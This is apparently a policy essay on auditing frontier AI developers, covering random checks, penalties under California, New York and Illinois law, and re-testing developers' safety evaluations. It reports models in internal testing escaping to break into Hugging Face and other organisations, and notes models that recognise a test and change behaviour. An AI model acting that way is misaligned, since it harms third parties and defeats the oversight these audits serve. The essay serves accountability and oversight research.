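Gerardino and colleagues suggest changing the audit checklist, or adjusting audit rates and penalties for each procedure, so that officials don't gain by choosing a less transparent procedure. For AI, a legally required minimum set of tests would stop a developer from escaping scrutiny by promising nothing. Auditors could also report what a developer's safety framework leaves out and rank deviations from it by seriousness. A developer that discovers a problem through an extra test and reports it promptly should face a smaller penalty than one that never looked.

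Auditors should look especially closely at exemptions. In Chile, more than half of the shift to direct contracts relied on the claim that the purchase was an emergency. AI developers claim exemptions too. xAI, for example, argued that its model was only for coding. Google initially said that the evaluations of an older model covered its updated Deep Think mode. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, which led Gallagher to suspect that the update had been running on a new model all along. An auditor could require a written reason each time a developer decides that a rule doesn't apply, and check a larger share of those decisions than of ordinary releases.

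### What to announce and what to keep secret

An authority gains little by hiding that it audits. Banerjee and colleagues used their data to simulate different police campaigns. In the simulations, the best campaign against drivers who didn't know it was coming reduced drunk driving by 67%. Announcing it in advance raised the reduction to 72%, because drivers became cautious without first meeting a checkpoint. The police never tried announcing a campaign, so the 72% figure depends on the model. But the result is consistent with what happened in Olken's villages, where teams stole less because they knew an audit was coming.

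Secrecy is useful for the details that would help a developer prepare for one particular check.

| Part of the audit | Announce it beforehand? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| That audits will happen, and the penalties | Yes | A developer has to know about a risk to respond to it |
| The rules, and which records to keep | Yes | Developers can then comply and preserve the evidence |
| The method for drawing the sample | Yes | Outsiders can check that the draw is fair |
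| The claims, models and dates in the sample | Only after the developer has handed over its full list and preserved the records | It could otherwise repair just those items |
| Dates of security inspections | No | Good security for one week a year is worth little |
| The questions in a new test | No | The developer could train the model on them |
| How many checks remain this year | No | The developer could relax after the last one |

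Unpredictable audits cost more to run. Chile's fish service found the unpredictable schedule harder to manage because inspectors had to be on call for longer. An AI auditor may need the developer's computers and engineers to run a test, so it can't always arrive without warning. It could ask the developer to preserve its records, then reveal the sample and begin work a day or two later. Outside evaluators who already work inside a company could make unannounced checks more cheaply, but the staff would get to know their habits. The evaluators would need to vary what they ask for, and perhaps swap subjects with a colleague every few months.

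An auditor with very few checks should concentrate them rather than spread them all at random. Suppose a developer keeps a promise only if the chance of a check is above 20%, and the auditor has time for checks on two promises whose chances add up to 30%. If the auditor splits this evenly, each promise has a 15% chance of being checked and the developer keeps neither. If the auditor puts all 30% on one promise, the developer keeps that one. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak similarly conclude that, in the long run, fish market inspectors prevent more sales by concentrating on one market if there are few enough inspectors.

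The police simulations suggest that even when most checks go to one place, a few should go elsewhere. When drivers already knew how the police worked, the best campaign put 90% of its checkpoints on the drivers' favourite road and 10% on the others, so drunk drivers risked being caught on every road. An AI auditor with a small budget could likewise promise to examine the tests for biological weapons risk at every major release, and use any remaining time for surprise checks on everything else.

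## What must follow when an audit finds a violation?

An unannounced audit can uncover a broken commitment, but it doesn't by itself penalize the violator. Olken's auditors found problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but hardly anyone faced prosecution. Under the deterrence condition, the chance and size of a penalty matter as much as the audit.

Research on Brazil, Puerto Rico and the United States suggests that publishing a finding hurts the violator when readers understand it and can soon act on it, and that fear of legal trouble can deter corruption after an election has passed. American state laws cap fines for AI developers at a few million dollars per violation. Fines of that size would hardly affect the largest companies, so deterrence has to come mostly from other sanctions.

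### Audit reports before an election

The CGU, the Brazilian agency that picks municipalities for audit by lottery, sends each report to prosecutors and the local legislature and releases a summary to the media. The lottery also determined when each report came out. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) used this timing to study 373 municipalities whose first-term mayors could run again in October 2004. It compared mayors whose audit findings the CGU published before the election with a control group whose audits came after it.

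Ferraz and Finan counted how many violations in each report involved rigged purchasing, diverted money or inflated prices. In one town, the government paid 5 million reais for a road worth about 1 million. The contractor had no construction experience, hired another firm to build the road for 1.8 million, and gave the mayor's family an apartment.

On average, publishing an audit made no clear difference to whether mayors won re-election. Mayors with a published audit were 3.6 percentage points less likely to win, with a standard error of 5.3 points. But this average combined gains for clean mayors with losses for corrupt ones. Among mayors whose reports came out after the election, about 40% won, almost regardless of what the auditors found. When the report came out before the election, about 53% of mayors won if it listed no corruption, and about 20% won if it listed three violations.

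The pattern is striking but imprecise, because each level of corruption covers only about 75 municipalities. In Ferraz and Finan's preferred estimate, each additional violation lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points, which is significant only at the 10% level. That estimate leaves out 11 municipalities with more than five violations. Including them lowers the estimate to 3.8 points, which could easily be due to chance.

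Voters seem to have judged the report against the corruption they already expected. A clean report improved their opinion of a mayor, and only a report with more violations than usual lowered it.

Local radio strengthened both reactions. In towns with one AM station, a report with two violations cut the chance of re-election by 11 percentage points, while a clean report raised it by 17. Few Brazilians in small towns read newspapers, and radio hosts took calls from listeners about bad services and scandals. The lottery did not assign radio stations, so towns that had one might have differed in other ways, though the result held after adjusting for education, urbanization and political competition.

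### Prosecutors and press releases

A corrupt mayor risks more than losing an election. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, used the same lottery to study the later effects of CGU audits. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*, they studied 1,949 municipalities between 2006 and 2013. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and raised the chance of later legal action by 20%.

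Avis and colleagues built a model of how politicians weigh the money they could steal against the risks. They concluded that corruption fell mostly because mayors saw a greater threat of consequences outside elections, such as legal punishment. The 8% reduction is estimated from random assignment, but this explanation for it depends on the model. Brazil did not run a lottery that assigned audits with and without prosecution, which would have tested the explanation directly.

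The benefits of municipal audits in Puerto Rico faded. *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, 2016) found considerably less corruption where a report was due shortly before an election, and mayors in those places won re-election more often. But the next round of audits found no less corruption in their municipalities than elsewhere. Apparently, the mayors behaved well only while voters were about to see a report. The timing of these audits followed a schedule rather than a lottery, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than Brazil's.

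Publicity can also work without an election. In 2009, the US workplace safety agency OSHA began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cutoff. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) compared cases just above and just below the cutoff. After a press release, other nearby workplaces in the same industry broke fewer rules and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed about 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement in compliance. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers improved compliance to avoid costly reactions from their own workers.

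| Study | What followed a finding | What was random | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferraz and Finan | Publication before an election | Whether the audit came before or after the vote | Corrupt mayors lost votes and clean ones gained |
| Avis and colleagues | Publication and possible legal action | Which municipalities had a past audit | 8% less corruption later |
| Bobonis and colleagues | Publication before an election | Nothing; a schedule set the timing | Less corruption at first, but no lasting drop |
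| Johnson | A press release naming the employer | Nothing; a penalty cutoff made the comparison close to random | Other employers complied more |

Legal action may explain why the improvement lasted in Brazil but not in Puerto Rico. A prosecutor can reopen a case years later, while voters may have to wait four years to punish a mayor. But the two places differ in many other ways, and neither study compared them.

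### Who would act on a finding about an AI developer?

A voter needs no training to understand that the mayor paid five times too much for a road. An AI auditor might find that the developer made too little effort to draw out a model's abilities in a biology test. Most of the model's users could not judge how serious that is, and few would switch to a competitor because of it.

Publicity aimed at groups that can understand the finding and act on it should have more effect than a press release aimed at everyone. A bank's technology department can refuse to renew a contract, and a researcher can take a job elsewhere. Johnson's result is encouraging here because AI developers compete for a small number of specialists who can easily move. Government buyers and insurers also have staff who can read a technical report.

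The report has to make the buyer's decision easy. A useful report would list each commitment the auditor examined, mark it as kept or broken, and use the same categories for every developer so that buyers could compare them. It should also come out before large customers choose a supplier, since a report on a model the developer has already replaced would be of little help to them.

Illinois falls short of this because the developer writes the public summary, and a reader may have to search a long, redacted report to find a deviation. The Illinois General Assembly's act lets the developer redact trade secrets and other sensitive material even when the attorney general asks to see the report.

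Clean audits deserve as much publicity as bad ones. In Brazil, mayors gained a lot from clean reports because voters had suspected worse. Many people suspect AI developers too, so a credible report that a company had kept its promises might win it customers. The average effect on developers' business would also be a poor measure of an audit system. In Brazil, the average electoral effect was close to zero, although the reports seem to have helped voters tell honest mayors from corrupt ones.

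Johnson's main finding, that other firms improved when OSHA named one in a press release, may not fully apply to AI developers. A factory owner may learn from the press release that OSHA is active in the area. AI developers already follow each other's troubles in the news, so they would learn little from another bad headline. They would learn much more the first time a regulator fined a developer or delayed a model release.

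### How large are the fines?

The table compares the maximum fines with two levels of revenue. The first is $500 million, the state laws' cutoff for a large developer. The second is $20 billion, roughly the annual rate that OpenAI's finance chief said the company had passed by the end of 2025.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.005% |
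| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 0.2%, then 0.6% | 0.005%, then 0.015% |
| Illinois act | The same as New York | 0.2%, then 0.6% | 0.005%, then 0.015% |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Slightly over 3% | 3% |

A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. The maximum European fine would cost it $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue.

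The state fines apply to each violation, but the acts don't define how to count violations. If a developer skips five promised tests, it might have broken its framework once or five times. In the earlier example, the developer gained $10 million by skipping its biology tests. Even if the developer were certain to pay the maximum fine for each violation, California would have to prove 11 violations to make skipping the tests unprofitable, and New York or Illinois would have to prove five.

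Earlier drafts set higher maximum fines. Late amendments in California cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis. New York lowered its limits from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But $30 million is only 0.15% of $20 billion, so the original fines would not have deterred a large developer from an expensive violation either.

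In Illinois, failing to get the required audit carries the same penalty as other violations, so a developer that expected a damaging report could refuse to hire an auditor and pay at most $1 million for a first violation. New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, a rule that resembles a licence requirement. The New York State Senate's text sets the penalty for failing to file one at $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, and Illinois uses the same figure.

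Small fines can still enforce duties that cost little to meet. Publishing a framework is one of these, so the threat of a $1 million fine and a lawsuit should be enough. Enforcing publication fits the purpose that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues attribute to SB 53, which is to produce evidence for later policy. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The fines are too small to enforce promises that cost more to keep, such as holding back a model until its safeguards work.

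In all three states, only the attorney general can seek the penalties for breaking a framework or making a false statement. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California's act contains no such statement. The chance that a finding leads to a fine therefore depends on the priorities and budget of one office in each state.

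### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which was an early test of this system. The break-in triggered no disclosure duty under SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI revealed its models' role voluntarily. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state also concluded that the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold.

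The definition of a "critical safety incident" explains why. In AGORA's copy of the act, it covers four situations:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

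A model that breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. The last comes closest, but it applies only if the model deceives its developer, and it excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke such deception. Late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm, according to the Assembly's analysis. New York and Illinois use the same four categories, so their 72-hour reporting deadlines probably wouldn't have applied to this incident either.

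State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blames Governor Newsom, who vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, before signing this one. Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have accepted the original. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another party's security controls "and compromise the third party's confidential information", in the wording Constantin quotes.

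The "and" in OpenAI's proposed legal definition would leave a gap. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that OpenAI had sent incident notices to 100 outside organizations by 30 September. It notified an organization if OpenAI's models had got past the organization's security controls or might have made an online service less available. If a model took a hospital's website offline without exposing data, the incident would meet OpenAI's own standard for a notice, but apparently not its proposed legal definition.

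Although the reporting rule did not apply, the state could still act. At the end of September, the California Department of Justice announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it had subpoenaed the company as part of a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident and others involving OpenAI's models. Attorney General Rob Bonta said that developers whose models carry out or enable cyberattacks "can and should be held legally accountable", and that his office would determine whether this was such a case. According to Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026), he also said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Duball also mentions reports of an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission.

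No fine against a frontier developer under SB 53 appears to have been announced by early December. The subpoena still matters because it gives the state something like an auditor's access to OpenAI's records. The state could learn, for example, whether OpenAI followed its own framework, which SB 53 requires even when no incident is reportable. But the state began investigating only after a very public break-in, and a skipped test would not create a public event like that to prompt an investigation.

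### Sanctions that cost more than the fine

A delayed release may be the most promising alternative, because it takes away what the developer gained by cheating. If a developer has a 25% chance of paying a penalty, the penalty has to exceed $40 million to deter a violation that earns $10 million. Suppose the developer earned that $10 million by skipping its biology tests and releasing its model three weeks early. If a week of delay costs as much as a week of early release earned, a delay of just over 12 weeks would be enough.

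A delay also costs a company more as it grows. A developer that earns ten times as much from a model loses ten times as much for each week it waits, so the legislature would not have to keep raising the penalty. None of the three state acts lists a delay among its penalties, though the European Commission can order a recall.

A mistaken delay would hurt customers as well as the developer, and a regulator that fears making one might never order any. Delaying a release also doesn't stop internal use. The models that attacked Hugging Face were in internal testing, and a developer that has to wait 12 weeks could use the model for its own work in the meantime. The order would need to restrict risky internal uses too.

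Governments could also refuse to buy from a developer that breaks a serious commitment. They have experts who can read an audit report, and one large contract can be worth far more than a $3 million fine. This works less well if an agency depends on the model, because the refusal would also hurt the agency. Federal contracts might also weaken state enforcement, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency.

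Lawsuits by victims could cost a developer more than any of the state fines. The three acts leave duties under other laws in place, so a company like Hugging Face may still be able to sue for its losses. An earlier audit report of weak test environments would be valuable evidence that the developer knew of the danger. But if a developer misreports a test and nobody is harmed, there may be no one with losses to sue over. Insurance has the same weakness, since an insurer would raise its premium after a bad audit only if it expected claims.

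An authority will need several of these sanctions, because if it can only impose a trivial fine or shut a company down, it will often do neither. Gujarat's pollution board seldom closed a plant that was slightly over the limit. For a minor deviation, an AI regulator could order the developer to correct its report and publish the correction. It could reserve delays for cases where the developer skipped tests that a release decision depended on, and add a fine tied to revenue if the developer lied about them.

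### Would harsher penalties make developers report less?

If every admission leads to punishment, developers may stop looking for problems or stop reporting them. This would be especially damaging in AI, where regulators depend on developers for most of what they know.

If confessing doesn't reduce the fine, a larger fine gives developers a stronger incentive to hide violations. Suppose a developer discovers that it misreported a test, and it has a 10% chance of getting caught if it stays silent. With a $1 million fine, confessing costs $1 million and hiding costs $100,000 on average, so hiding saves $900,000. With a $100 million fine, hiding saves $90 million on average.

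A discount for self-reporting can reverse this. If the developer pays $100 million when someone else discovers the problem but only $5 million when it reports the problem itself, reporting is cheaper than the expected $10 million cost of hiding. Whether a developer reports therefore depends more on the gap between the two penalties than on their overall severity. A large penalty for concealment allows a generous discount, which a $1 million cap does not.

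The discount for confessing can't be too generous, or a developer could break a promise deliberately, collect the gain and then confess. If skipping a test earns $10 million, the penalty after a confession has to exceed $10 million. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the penalty for hiding the violation then has to exceed $100 million. An honest mistake earns the developer much less, so the authority can forgive it almost entirely. To distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate violations, the authority needs dated records of who decided what, and a developer that has destroyed those records should not get the discount.

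SB 53 encourages reporting by keeping incident reports out of public records. The state's annual summaries, due from January 2027, will combine and anonymize the reports. Penalties depend on the severity of the violation, but the act does not guarantee a lower penalty for a developer that reports its own violation. The maximum penalty for failing to report an incident is also no higher than for other violations.

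Customers and employees can't react to an incident if it is kept secret from them. One compromise would be to keep promptly reported incidents confidential for a limited time while the developer fixes the problem and warns anyone affected. If an auditor or victim discovered the incident first, the developer would be named immediately.

The Hugging Face case offers only weak evidence on how developers respond. OpenAI disclosed its escape without a legal duty to do so and then faced a subpoena, which might discourage other companies from disclosing. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI may have expected someone to trace it. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later, but California had not yet served the subpoena, so their disclosures don't show how companies respond to one. The next developer to discover an escape that no victim has noticed will know that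 OpenAI was subpoenaed after disclosing, and current law may not require it to report the escape to anyone.

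## How could random checks test a developer's own evaluations?

A regulator can punish a developer for misreporting a test only if somebody can show that the report was wrong. Outsiders often check tests of ordinary abilities such as coding and science, and in 2025 and 2026 they repeated dozens of published tests and mostly got similar scores. Hardly anyone outside the companies repeats the safety tests. An auditor could draw claims at random from a developer's safety reports and rerun those tests on the released model. Twenty checks would probably expose a developer that misreports often but would usually miss a single false claim, so the auditor should always check the few claims that matter most.

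### How a test report can mislead

The simplest failure is a wrong number, which can happen without dishonesty. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a re-run of three models on 14 tests from HELM, a public collection of AI test results. In the official records, the model Pythia scored zero on one test because its answers had come back empty. In the re-run, it produced real answers and scored low, but above zero.

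Selective reporting is harder to spot because every published number can be correct. A model that solves 350 of 500 problems scores 70%, but if the developer leaves out 23 that it failed, the score rises to 73%. Omissions can also be innocent. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI evaluated two of its models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, because of trouble with the test infrastructure.

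A developer can also put too little effort into drawing out a model's capabilities. Models often do better with more computing power per answer, so a low-budget test may miss what a determined user could achieve. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, suggested asking how well a model would do with good supporting software and $1,000 spent on running it. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Brown's argument that most safety frameworks predate this way of improving results.

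Finally, the developer may have tested a different model from the one it released. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, found that OpenAI's o3 model scored lower on a set of hard mathematics problems than OpenAI had reported. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports Epoch's suggestion that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, more computing power or a different selection of problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said the public version was "a different model" tuned for chat and products.

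### Google's Deep Think release

Google's Deep Think update of 12 February 2026 may be another case. Deep Think makes Gemini 3 reason for longer, and the updated version scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, more than double Gemini 3 Pro's score. Google published no safety results with the update.

The 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* commits the company to a new risk assessment after a material increase in performance. But it lets Google skip steps where an earlier assessment "is still appropriate", and Google decides when that is.

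Google at first relied on its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro. According to thezvi, it later corrected its position, saying that the framework did not technically require new tests but that it had done some anyway and would share them soon.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* announcement calls the model "the upgraded core intelligence" behind the Deep Think results, which supports Gallagher's suspicion that the update had been running on a new model. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 on its own, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the new model rather than longer reasoning.

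Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), published with the new model, describes a full evaluation under the framework, focused on Deep Think mode. The model did not reach any of the capability levels that would require stronger safeguards. On AI research tasks, it scored 1.27 on a scale based on human performance, up from its predecessor's 1.04, but stayed below the alert level. In cybersecurity, it reached the alert level, as Gemini 3 Pro had, and Deep Think mode did not appear to make it more capable.

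If these results are right, the update was probably no more dangerous than Google said. But the card dates them only to February 2026, so an outsider can't tell whether Google finished the tests before 12 February or during the following week. An auditor with dated test logs could quickly find out. She would also need the old framework, since Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) replaced it in April.

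Outsiders had checked the performance claim more carefully than the safety claim. The ARC Prize Foundation verified the 84.6% score using questions it does not publish, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think model evaluation* (2026). The model card names no outside body that checked the safety results.

### What outsiders found when they repeated the tests

Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, with its own results for eight leading models. Each model came from a different developer, and they included GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1. The published scores ranged from 2.7 points below Epoch's to 2.8 points above, and chance could explain each of the gaps. On average, the published scores were 0.7 points higher.

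This is good evidence against large exaggerations on that test, but not against small ones. Epoch's own scores had a standard error of two or three points, so a developer could have added three points to its result undetected.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, done at Amazon's cloud computing company. The team tried to reproduce 66 published scores on tests in which models use tools to write software or do other computer tasks, running each model five times. They matched 44 scores within the margin of error, beat 17 and fell short of five. Four of those five were on SWE-Bench-Pro, where the public test files accidentally included later versions of the code that models were supposed to fix. This leak could raise a score by up to 6.9%, which may explain why some published scores were too high.

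The 17 scores that Gupta and colleagues beat are more worrying for safety testing. In these cases, about a quarter of the total, outsiders got a higher score from a model than its developer had reported. Such an error in a coding test only undersells the developer's product, but in a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, it could make a dangerous model look safe.

*How We Built This* describes a project that compared developers' scores with independent ones on 15 tests, using data up to March 2026. Developers' scores were typically about 0.2 points higher. The project's review of its own methods found 27 problems, and the project could not detect whether a developer had trained a model on the test questions.

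These comparisons suggest that leading developers rarely publish badly wrong scores on public tests, but they don't show that safety results are equally accurate. Anyone with access to a model can repeat a public test, so a false score is likely to be discovered and embarrass the developer. Safety tests often use private questions and versions of the model that outsiders can't get. Developers also want high scores in coding but low scores on dangerous capabilities, so accurate coding scores are weak evidence that they try hard when testing for dangerous capabilities.

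Independent checks of safety research seem to be rare. In a pilot sample of ten papers, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. Because the sample was so small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, and one person classified all the papers. Even for general performance, *The novelty exposed* (2026) found that only eight of 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights included any third-party evaluation.

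### Why honest scores can differ

A test score depends on much more than the model. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, makes a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified. The developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points between two ways of connecting to its model. Some companies that host models also cut answers short or return nothing, and the test then counts those answers as wrong.

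Some tests use another AI model to play the customer. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports that the choice of simulated customer could move a score by up to 23.7 points. When Gupta and colleagues removed the time and memory limits from one test, scores rose by roughly 5 to 10%.

Safety scores can be just as sensitive. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the rate of safe answers on a truthfulness test fell by 1 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model, when software split each task into pieces and combined the results. A developer could therefore report an accurate score that is a poor guide to how the model behaves in a customer's product.

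All these effects are much larger than the gaps Epoch found on GPQA Diamond. An auditor who gets a score 15 points below the published one has to find out whether she used the same settings before she can conclude that anyone lied. Often she can't find out. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 213 recorded results for GPT-5, most of them from third parties. For 95% of them, the record lacked at least one of two basic settings, the randomness of the model's answers and their maximum length. On one mathematics test, three organizations gave scores for GPT-5 that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

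Epoch writes that evaluators often have to experiment until they can replicate a known score. This helps them find faults, but an auditor who changes settings until her score matches the developer's, and then stops, will tend to confirm whatever the developer published.

### Reports that somebody could check

Reporting standards specify which details developers should publish. STREAM, a 2025 standard for reports on tests of chemical and biological capabilities, calls for enough detail for outsiders to judge a test's result, including how testers drew out the model's abilities. *EvalCards* (2025) proposes a shorter form for general use. For each capability, the developer would list the test, score, scoring method and prompts, and report results from plain questions separately from results obtained with special techniques. The developer would report safety tests in a similar way.

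A developer can fill in such a form entirely with false information, but the form is still useful because it turns a vague statement into one that an auditor can test. She can hardly check the statement "The model remains below our biology threshold", but she can check a report that on 3 March a particular version, with web search switched on, answered 41% of 300 questions correctly against a threshold of 60%.

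Readers also need to know how much an auditor checked for herself. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show this. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system, while at the higher levels she checks more for herself and examines the whole company.

Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level 1 and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but they say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

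Random re-checks would fit the aims of level 2 because they replace some of the developer's statements with the auditor's own measurements. They could not reach level 4 by themselves, because if a developer hides an entire model, the list the auditor draws from will contain no claims about it.

### A checking procedure

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a basic version of random re-checking, in which an independent evaluator repeats 2% of the results that organizations submit to a shared pool. The evaluator would check every organization at least once per cycle and focus the remaining checks on scores close to a cutoff. A fuller procedure for frontier developers could have seven steps.

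1. The auditor lists every checkable claim in the developer's reports. She also gets a log of all test runs, including unpublished ones, and compares it with the developer's records of computing use to look for missing runs.
2. The developer fixes its records before it knows which claims the auditor will check. It gives her a digital fingerprint of each log, test and model. This is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.
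3. The auditor selects the gravest claims for certain checks and draws others by a lottery that outsiders can verify.
4. She repeats the selected tests on the released model, whose fingerprint must match the one on file.
5. She compares the results using a margin for chance that she set beforehand.
6. She publishes the outcome of every check, including those that confirmed the developer's claim and those she couldn't complete.
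7. A different team repeats some of her work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

Comparing logs with reports in the first step guards against selective reporting, which re-running published tests can't reveal. If a developer ran a biology test six times and published only the lowest score, the auditor might repeat that run and get the same score. She would discover the problem only by seeing the other five scores.

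The fourth step needs the developer's cooperation. A released model may refuse to answer dangerous questions, so testers often need a version without those refusals to measure how well it can answer them. The auditor should get that version too, along with training records that connect it to the public one. Otherwise the developer could give her a weaker model.

The auditor should run each test once with the developer's settings, to check whether the published score is accurate, and once with the best methods she knows, to check whether the developer tried hard enough. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* similarly proposes that, for all the test scores companies publish with a new model, an outside auditor report one result from the company's setup and one from a standard setup. The auditor should write down her settings before she begins, so that she can't keep adjusting them until the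 scores agree.

A successful re-run confirms only that the test produces the reported result. If a model recognizes the test and changes its behavior, the developer and the auditor may both get the same misleading score.

### How large a gap is suspicious?

Suppose a model's true score on a certain kind of question is 80%, and the developer and the auditor each draw 200 questions from the same large pool. Each score has a standard error of about 2.8 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of 4 points. Even if both parties report honestly, their scores will differ by more than 8 points about one time in 20.

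That margin is too narrow for an auditor who makes many comparisons. If she checks 20 honest claims, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a gap of more than 8 points. Raising the margin to 12 points lowers the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, but a developer that inflated a score by 10 points would then go undetected about 70% of the time.

If each run used 2,000 questions instead of 200, the auditor could narrow the margin to less than 4 points without raising the risk of a false alarm. She could also compare the published score with the developer's own log. If the log shows 73% and the report gives 80%, chance can't explain the difference, as it could between two separate runs.

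An auditor whose result differs from the published figure should ask the developer to explain the gap before making an accusation. The developer may be able to show that the company hosting the model for the auditor cut off the model's answers, as happened in some of Epoch's tests. If the developer can't explain the gap and its log doesn't support the published figure, the auditor has evidence that a regulator could use.

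### How many claims to check

Suppose a developer's reports contain 100 claims, five of them false, and an auditor checks 20 at random. The first claim she draws has a 95 in 100 chance of being true. If it is, the second has a 94 in 99 chance, and so on. Multiplying all 20 fractions gives a 32% chance that she draws only true claims, so she has a 68% chance of drawing at least one false one.

In general, if K of N claims are false and the auditor draws n of them, her chance of drawing at least one false claim is

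1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

She may also draw a false claim and not notice that it is false. If she has an 80% chance of detecting each false claim she re-checks, her chance of catching at least one of the five falls from 68% to 59%.

| False claims among 100 | 20 perfect checks | 20 checks with an 80% detection rate | 45 perfect checks |
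|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 16% | 45% |
| 5 | 68% | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | 84% | Over 99% |

If five of a developer's 100 claims are false, an auditor must check 45 at random to have a 95% chance of catching at least one, even if every check is accurate. If each check has only an 80% chance of detecting a false claim, the auditor needs 56. *Unified Evaluation Framework* proposes repeating 2% of results, which would be much too weak for a single developer. Two perfect checks would catch this developer only about 10% of the time. A 2% rate makes more sense for estimating how common errors are across thousands of results.

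Even if 20 perfect checks find nothing wrong, the auditor can be 95% confident only that fewer than 13 of the 100 claims are false. Her report should give that figure, since a headline like "all 20 claims confirmed" could lead readers to assume that the other 80 are true.

Random checks are weakest against a developer that tells the truth 99 times and lies once. If the auditor checks a random 20% of the claims and detects 80% of the lies she checks, she has a 16% chance of catching that lie. To deter it, the penalty would have to be more than six times what the developer gained from lying, even if a penalty always followed detection. A developer that lies only once will probably lie about something important, such as whether its model reached a dangerous threshold.

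The auditor should therefore check the most serious claims every time. If five of the 100 claims decide whether the developer may release the model, she could check all five and draw the other 15 from the remaining 95. She would then be certain to check any false claim among the five, instead of having a 20% chance. This would somewhat weaken the check on the other claims. If five of those 95 are false, her chance of drawing at least one falls from 68% to 59%.

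An auditor can strengthen random checks by promising to check every claim once she confirms one deliberate falsehood. A developer with five false claims would then have a 59% chance of losing all five, even if the re-checks were imperfect. Each additional lie would make the earlier ones more likely to be caught.

The 80% detection rate is an assumption. To measure the real rate, an authority could ask the developer to help plant ten false scores among the claims without telling the auditor which they are. If she caught only four, the authority would know that her clean reports deserve less trust. It would have to remove the planted scores before the claims were published.

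### Paying for the checks

Repeating an automated test can be cheap. The ARC Prize Foundation's run of Gemini 3.1 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 cost $0.96 per task, according to figures that thezvi quotes. At that price, running a model five times on 1,000 tasks would cost about $4,800, and 15 such checks would cost $72,000. Tests in which a model works for hours would cost more, and specialists to set up the tests and investigate mismatches would add to the bill. Even so, the computing cost of a modest sample would be trivial for a large developer.

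Reviews that depend on human judgement take far more time. *Lessons from External Review of a Frontier AI Safety Case* describes an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total, and the company had little involvement. Twenty reviews of that size would take one person more than six years.

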